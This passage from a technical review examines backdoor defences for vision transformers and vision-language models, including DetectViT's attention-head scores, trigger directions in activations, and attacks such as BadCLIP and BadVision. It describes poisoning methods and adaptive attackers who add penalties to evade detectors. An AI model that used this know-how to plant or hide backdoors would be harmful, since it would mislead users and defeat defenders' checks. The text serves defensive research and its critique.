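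Vision-language models that generate an answer by gradually filling in masked words can also tolerate heavy image masking. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that three such models kept about 90% of their clean performance with 45% of the image tokens masked. Masking the most influential tokens weakened the backdoors, and the paper's method then replaces poisoned answers in the training data with the model's answers to masked images. Unlike BYE, it can keep the affected examples.

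### Attackers who know the defence

Rong et al. and Jiang et al. both tested attackers who paste several copies of the trigger into an image to spread out the model's attention. With triggers at several grid points, BYE still reduced attack success to 1.16%, although about a fifth of the examples it discarded were clean. PurMM reduced it to 2.93% with two copies and 3.57% with three. This is an advantage over masking with a single black square, which cannot cover copies in different places. But neither team trained a model to keep attention away from the trigger, so these tests only cover an attacker who knows a little about the defense.

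Zhang and colleagues did train such models. They added one of three penalties to the training objective, designed to lower the ratio of image to text attention, to bring CleanSight's own score into the clean range, or to spread attention evenly over the image tokens. These are the attack success rates before and after CleanSight:

| Penalty | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the attention ratio | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% | 98.4% → 7.4% |
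| Imitate clean scores | 88.4% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% | 52.7% → 4.2% |
| Spread attention evenly | 89.4% → 0% | 97.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The results don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a backdoor has to redirect attention and cannot hide this without ceasing to work. CleanSight still flagged at least 92% of the triggered inputs in every case, so the penalties meant to prevent detection mostly failed. In six of the nine runs, the attack was hardly any weaker before the defence was applied, which suggests that the attacker could have used a stronger penalty. They don't report how strong the penalties were or whether they tried other settings. As with Februus, the designers of the defence also designed the attacks against it.

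Later work confirms that CleanSight's detector can fail. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as CleanSight, reports a detection score of 0.58 for a new attack, compared with 0.85 to 1.00 for six older ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

CleanSight's threat model excludes attackers who alter the vision transformer, because a defender can compare its weights with the published ones. That check doesn't help if the published vision transformer already contains the backdoor, as in the BadVision attack.

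## Detecting triggers from differences between attention heads (2026)

Someone who downloads a backdoored vision transformer can also look for traces of the trigger in the model's internal computations. Blocking uses those computations only through a single attention map that combines all heads and layers. More recent work has tracked the trigger through the layers and compared the heads with each other.

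### A trigger as a direction in the activations

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied how backdoored models represent a trigger they have learned. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger, which a defender would not have. They ran each model on pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added, and recorded the activations, the vectors that the tokens carry from one layer to the next. For each layer they averaged the difference:

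r = average of (x_triggered − x_clean)

where x is either the CLS token's vector or the vectors of all tokens joined together. The result, r, is the backdoor direction for that layer.

An average difference always exists, so they had to show that the model uses it. They took 33 backdoored ViT-Base models from a public collection, covering several attacks and three datasets, in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. If the model uses the difference, adding r to the activations of clean images should imitate the trigger, and subtracting it from those of triggered images should cancel it. When they changed the activations of all tokens, adding r made the models classify 93.7% of clean images as the target class, and subtracting it restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images. When they changed only the CLS token, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%.

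They also edited the weights so that the layers could no longer produce anything along this direction:

W_new = W − rrᵀW

with r scaled to length 1. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. The exception was the blended overlay on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time in one model. These are strong results, because removing one direction disabled most of the backdoors and did little other damage. Karayalçin and colleagues don't offer the edit as a defence, since computing r requires the trigger.

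Steering the CLS token has no effect until the layer where information about the trigger reaches it, so the same experiment also identifies that layer. Information about fixed patterns, such as a BadNets patch, arrives late. In a small DeiT model, steering worked only in the last few layers for BadNets, but from around the middle of the model for WaNet. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that WaNet's faint warp changes every patch slightly, so the model can detect it in each token separately, whereas a fixed pattern has different parts in different positions.

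This is fairly encouraging for blocking, because an attention map has a good chance of locating a patch trigger if the trigger's information stays in its own tokens for most of the model. However, nobody had trained these models to hide the route this information takes through them.

Karayalçin and colleagues argue that defences based on abnormal attention work well only against patch triggers. Their two examples are blocking and Khoa Doan and colleagues' patch dropping and shuffling, although the second counts label changes and doesn't use attention weights. Karayalçin's team didn't run either defence or measure attention, but their layer results suggest a reason for the weakness. If each token can reveal a warp by itself, no patch has to attract unusual attention.

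They also propose a check that needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It counts how many early-layer weights align strongly with each class's row in the final classifier, and flags the model if one class's count is far higher than the others. The check easily detected WaNet and BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in an image. ISSBA was borderline, and the check missed patch triggers completely. It therefore complements blocking, though Karayalçin and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls training could bypass it fairly easily.

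### What a trigger does to separate heads

Huang and colleagues had also noted in their BackdoorIDS paper that concentrated attention reveals patch triggers but misses overlays that cover the image. Their next method, DetectViT, appeared in November 2026 and is meant to detect both kinds of trigger from attention weights.

On clean images, different heads attend to different parts of the picture, and most concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A conspicuous patch trigger makes nearly all heads attend to the same spot, which Huang and colleagues call complete attention hijacking. A faint trigger over the whole image has an uneven effect, which they call partial attention hijacking. Some heads spread their attention over almost all patches, while others concentrate on the few where the trigger is strongest.

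*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) provides some independent evidence that backdoors affect individual heads. It studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space so that matching pairs lie close together. The trigger changed the concepts that CLIP's heads captured when the model had been fine-tuned on BadNets images, but left them largely unchanged when it had been fine-tuned on clean images.

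### The two scores

DetectViT runs the model once on each image and computes two numbers from the attention weights.

1. In each layer, take each head's attention from the CLS token to the patches and rescale it to add up to 1.
2. For every pair of heads in the layer, compute the cosine similarity of their attention, (a · b) / (‖a‖‖b‖). Average over all pairs to get the layer's consistency.
3. Compute the entropy of each head's attention with the formula that BYE uses, and then the variance of these entropies across the heads.
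4. Keep the highest consistency and the highest entropy variance found in any layer.
5. Flag the image if either score is above its threshold, μ + 3σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that score on a small set of clean images.

The clean images can come from any source. By default, Huang and colleagues used 128 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of plants and animals.

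Take a layer with two heads and an image of four patches:

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Consistency | Entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch trigger | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Whole-image trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the entropies are 1.39 and 0.17. Each is 0.61 from their mean, so their variance is 0.61², or 0.37. Suppose consistency on the calibration images has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and entropy variance has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The thresholds are then 0.55 and 0.14. The patch trigger exceeds the consistency threshold, the whole-image trigger exceeds the entropy-variance threshold, and the clean image exceeds neither.

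Real heads overlap much more than this. In the layer where they agreed most, average consistency on clean images was between 0.84 and 0.93 in the three models with patch triggers, and triggers raised it to between 0.98 and 1.00. A high score doesn't prove that the heads focus on the same small area, because two heads that both spread their attention evenly would also have a similarity of 1.

For the whole-image trigger in LLaVA's vision encoder, average entropy variance peaked at 2.26, compared with 1.04 on clean images. These correspond to standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0, and the entropy of a single head can't exceed 6.36.

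### BadCLIP and BadVision

Huang and colleagues' main tests use four attacks. BadViT and TrojViT have triggers designed to attract attention. The other two target pretrained vision encoders that many systems share.

In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to build a backdoor that would survive if the user retrained CLIP on clean data. They first optimised a patch so that the original, clean CLIP placed images carrying it close to descriptions and photographs of bananas. They then trained CLIP on 500,000 image–caption pairs, 1,500 of which had the patch and a banana caption. Because CLIP already associated the patch with bananas, this training had to change the weights only slightly, and later training on real bananas conflicted little with the backdoor.

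The patch made CLIP classify 98.81% of ImageNet photographs as bananas. After CleanCLIP, a defence that retrains the model on clean pairs, the rate was still 89.60%, while the rate for the best of the other attacks fell to 44.30%. Liang and colleagues assume the attacker controls the training, but the attack also works if the attacker can only poison the data.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, an attack whose trigger is faint noise over the whole image that changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. The attacker first optimises the noise so that adding it to any image moves the clean encoder's output towards its output for one chosen picture. The attacker then retrains the encoder to complete this match, leave its output for clean images unchanged, and ignore other noise patterns. Ignoring other patterns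 protects the backdoor from DECREE, a detector that searches for small patterns with an unusually uniform effect on an encoder.

The attack requires no changes to the language model. With the noise added, LLaVA-1.5 described the attacker's picture instead of the real one almost every time, and the same encoder had this effect in a larger version of LLaVA. On clean images, LLaVA's scores fell by only 1.4 points on average.

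### Detection results

Huang and colleagues put triggers on 5% of the test images. They tested five more attacks. BadEncoder and Drupe put backdoors in encoders trained without labels, and Label-Consistent is a clean-label attack. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth pattern, and the optimised overlay is a version of the blended trigger that the attacker tunes to the model. Each cell gives the share of triggered images flagged, then the share of clean images flagged.

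| Attack | DetectViT | BackdoorIDS | Patch dropping and shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% / 1.58% | 80.79% / 9.73% | 90.61% / 18.42% |
| TrojViT | 90.80% / 5.94% | 5.00% / 10.84% | 87.60% / 21.44% |
| BadCLIP | 100% / 0.17% | 93.24% / 16.88% | 86.97% / 26.78% |
| BadVision | 96.00% / 3.00% | 96.00% / 15.96% | – |
| BadEncoder | 99.37% / 5.33% | 96.04% / 17.12% | 85.44% / 21.58% |
| Drupe | 95.57% / 4.42% | 95.09% / 22.11% | 75.95% / 23.68% |
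| Low-frequency | 93.40% / 7.11% | 0.00% / 26.00% | 100% / 17.05% |
| Label-Consistent | 94.00% / 6.52% | 14.60% / 25.47% | 0.00% / 20.21% |
| Optimised overlay | 99.08% / 0.64% | 44.96% / 12.78% | 88.20% / 20.86% |

DetectViT has the lowest false-alarm rate of the three in every row, and no attack defeats it completely, though its detection rate isn't always the highest. It takes 0.012 to 0.023 seconds per image, compared with 3.3 seconds for BackdoorIDS on LLaVA's encoder.

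Three other detectors did no better overall. TeCo and Scale-Up alter the image and check whether the predicted label changes, so they don't work on models that produce free-form captions. They wrongly flagged between 31% and 65% of clean images in the tests of BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP. DeDe, which tries to reconstruct the image from its embedding, found only 7% of BadVision's triggers.

Patch dropping and shuffling worked much better against BadViT here than in Yuan and colleagues' tests, even though Huang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival defence, also had little reason to tune the method well.

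The BadCLIP test may also have been easier than one using the original attack. Liang and colleagues' default trigger is 16×16 pixels, while Huang and colleagues used 32×32. The CLIP encoder in this test divides the image into 32×32-pixel patches, so a 32×32 trigger in the exact centre fills one patch, and earlier work on BadViT found that such alignment increases attention.

Both scores were necessary. Consistency alone detected every BadViT and BadCLIP trigger and 90.4% of TrojViT's, but none of BadVision's. Entropy variance detected 96% of BadVision's triggers and, surprisingly, between 44% and 90% of the triggers in the three patch attacks.

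Drupe is an exception to the division between patches and overlays. Its trigger is a patch, but DetectViT caught it almost entirely through entropy variance. Drupe trains the encoder to make triggered embeddings resemble clean ones, which apparently reduces agreement between heads. The attacker's training method can therefore matter more than the trigger's appearance.

Huang and colleagues give no success rates for the five extra attacks. Karayalçin and colleagues had left out the low-frequency attack because it succeeded less than 5% of the time on the vision transformers they could download. The low-frequency attack probably worked in Huang and colleagues' own model, because three detectors that monitor the predicted label flagged nearly every triggered image. There is less evidence about whether the Label-Consistent attack worked.

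### False alarms and the choice of calibration images

If scores on clean images followed a bell curve, only about 0.13% would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. DetectViT uses two scores, so it would then flag at most about 0.3% of clean images. It flagged fewer than this in the BadCLIP test, but the rate for TrojViT was about twenty times as high.

In the BadVision test, DetectViT flagged 3.00% of clean images, probably because photographs of plants and animals have a different average score from the photographs in the test, which puts the threshold in the wrong place. The shape of the distribution isn't the main problem, since 99.68% of the clean images scored within three standard deviations of their own mean.

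Huang and colleagues tried seven collections of calibration images, using 128 images from each. The false-alarm rate for BadCLIP was 0.17% with iNaturalist, between 2.65% and 6.92% with five of the others, and 8.52% with photographs of food. For TrojViT it ranged from 3.66% to 13.73%. Detection rates hardly changed. The 0.17% is therefore the best case, and a defender who picks a collection without knowing how it will perform can more realistically expect a rate of several percent. Clean images from the system's own users would probably work better than any public collection.

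Even low false-positive rates produce many false alarms when triggers are rare. In the TrojViT test, DetectViT correctly flagged 454 images and wrongly flagged about 564. If one image in a thousand had a trigger, DetectViT would raise about 30 false alarms for every correct detection at its BadVision rates. BackdoorIDS would raise about five times as many.

### Attackers who know the scores

Huang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who adds DetectViT's scores to the training objective as a penalty. One version penalised the score that normally detects the attack, and another penalised both scores. Clean performance is accuracy for the first three attacks and a caption score for BadVision.

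| Attack | Penalty | Triggered images flagged | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.04 |
| BadViT | Consistency | 100% | 99.84% | 81.67 |
| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.66 |
| TrojViT | None, consistency or both | 90.80% | 100% | 85.17 |
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% | 61.39 |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 99.96% | 61.06 |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.32% | 14.93% | 61.42 |
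| BadVision | None | 96.00% | 99.00% | 85.40 |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0.00% | 35.00% | 85.20 |
| BadVision | Both | 0.00% | 11.00% | 83.00 |

The best result for the defence is that penalising consistency alone didn't help attackers using BadViT or BadCLIP. When the heads stopped agreeing, they began to differ in how concentrated their attention was, so the trigger could be detected from entropy variance instead.

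Huang and colleagues call the two scores "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors" and say an attacker can't suppress them without destroying the attack. Their own results contradict this. The BadVision attacker evaded detection on all 100 triggered images and still succeeded on 35 of them, while performance on clean images barely fell. A 35% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can submit several photographs. If attempts were independent, five would give an 88% chance of at least one success. The BadCLIP attacker kept a success rate of 14.93%, and even if every image DetectViT flagged was a successful attack, it caught only about 2% of the successes.

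Some of BadVision's remaining 35% may not come from the backdoor. When Liu and Zhang added similar noise for an encoder with no backdoor, LLaVA still described the attacker's picture for 21% of images from the same collection. The target picture was different, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the surviving backdoor is weaker than the 35% implies, but the user receives a false caption either way.

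The TrojViT rows are identical because this version of the attack puts the backdoor in the classification head, while the penalties act on the encoder, which the attacker never retrains. Huang and colleagues take the result as a sign that their scores work for any trigger that influences attention. But the runs don't test an informed attacker, who would change the trigger. Zheng and colleagues found that TrojViT's trigger worked nearly as well when they didn't design it to attract attention. Their original attack also starts with weights in both the last attention layer and the classifier, so an attacker could alter some of the attention.

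The BadViT result is harder to interpret. With both penalties, the model lost half of its clean accuracy and DetectViT still flagged every trigger. That could mean the two goals conflict. It could also mean the training went badly, because BadViT's trigger is designed to attract attention in every layer, and the paper doesn't mention redesigning it for this test. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would be unlikely to start with such a trigger.

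Huang and colleagues don't report how strong the penalties were or whether they tried several strengths. In the table, BadVision goes from 99% success with 96% detection to 35% success with no detection, with no results in between. A weaker penalty might have allowed a much higher success rate while still avoiding most alarms. A few more runs would have tested this. As with Februus and CleanSight, the defenders designed the attacks on their own defence.

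Huang and colleagues also didn't test DetectViT on the attacks most likely to evade it. AIBA hides a faint pattern on the object, where the model already attends, and *PASTA* trains the model to keep its attention map almost unchanged. DetectViT might still detect these attacks, because individual heads can change in ways that cancel out in a combined map. Both attacks appeared before DetectViT, and Huang and colleagues describe AIBA among the related attacks. They didn't test *BadCLIP++* (2026) either, a successor to BadCLIP that reports near-perfect success against nineteen earlier defences.

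The evidence supports a weaker claim, which Huang and colleagues make in the checklist at the end of their paper, that an attacker who evades the scores loses either attack success or clean performance. This was true in all three attacks where the penalties had something to act on. It is still unknown how much a more determined attacker would lose.

### What to do with a flagged image

DetectViT flags a suspicious image but doesn't repair it. That may be enough for a content filter, which can reject the image or send it to a person, but not for the self-driving cars that Februus was meant to protect.

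A defense could block the most attended region only in flagged images. Blocking lowers accuracy mainly because it covers part of every clean picture, so restricting it to a few percent of them would avoid most of that loss. The heads' agreement might also help place the square, since a patch trigger that draws nearly all heads to one spot reveals its location. Huang and colleagues didn't try this, and it wouldn't help with BadVision, whose noise covers the whole image.

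The method also needs a model with a CLS token. Swin, one of the transformers that DBIA attacked, has none. Huang and colleagues add that DetectViT can't detect backdoors triggered by a natural property of the image, such as an unfamiliar style, because the attacker adds no pattern that could disturb the heads.
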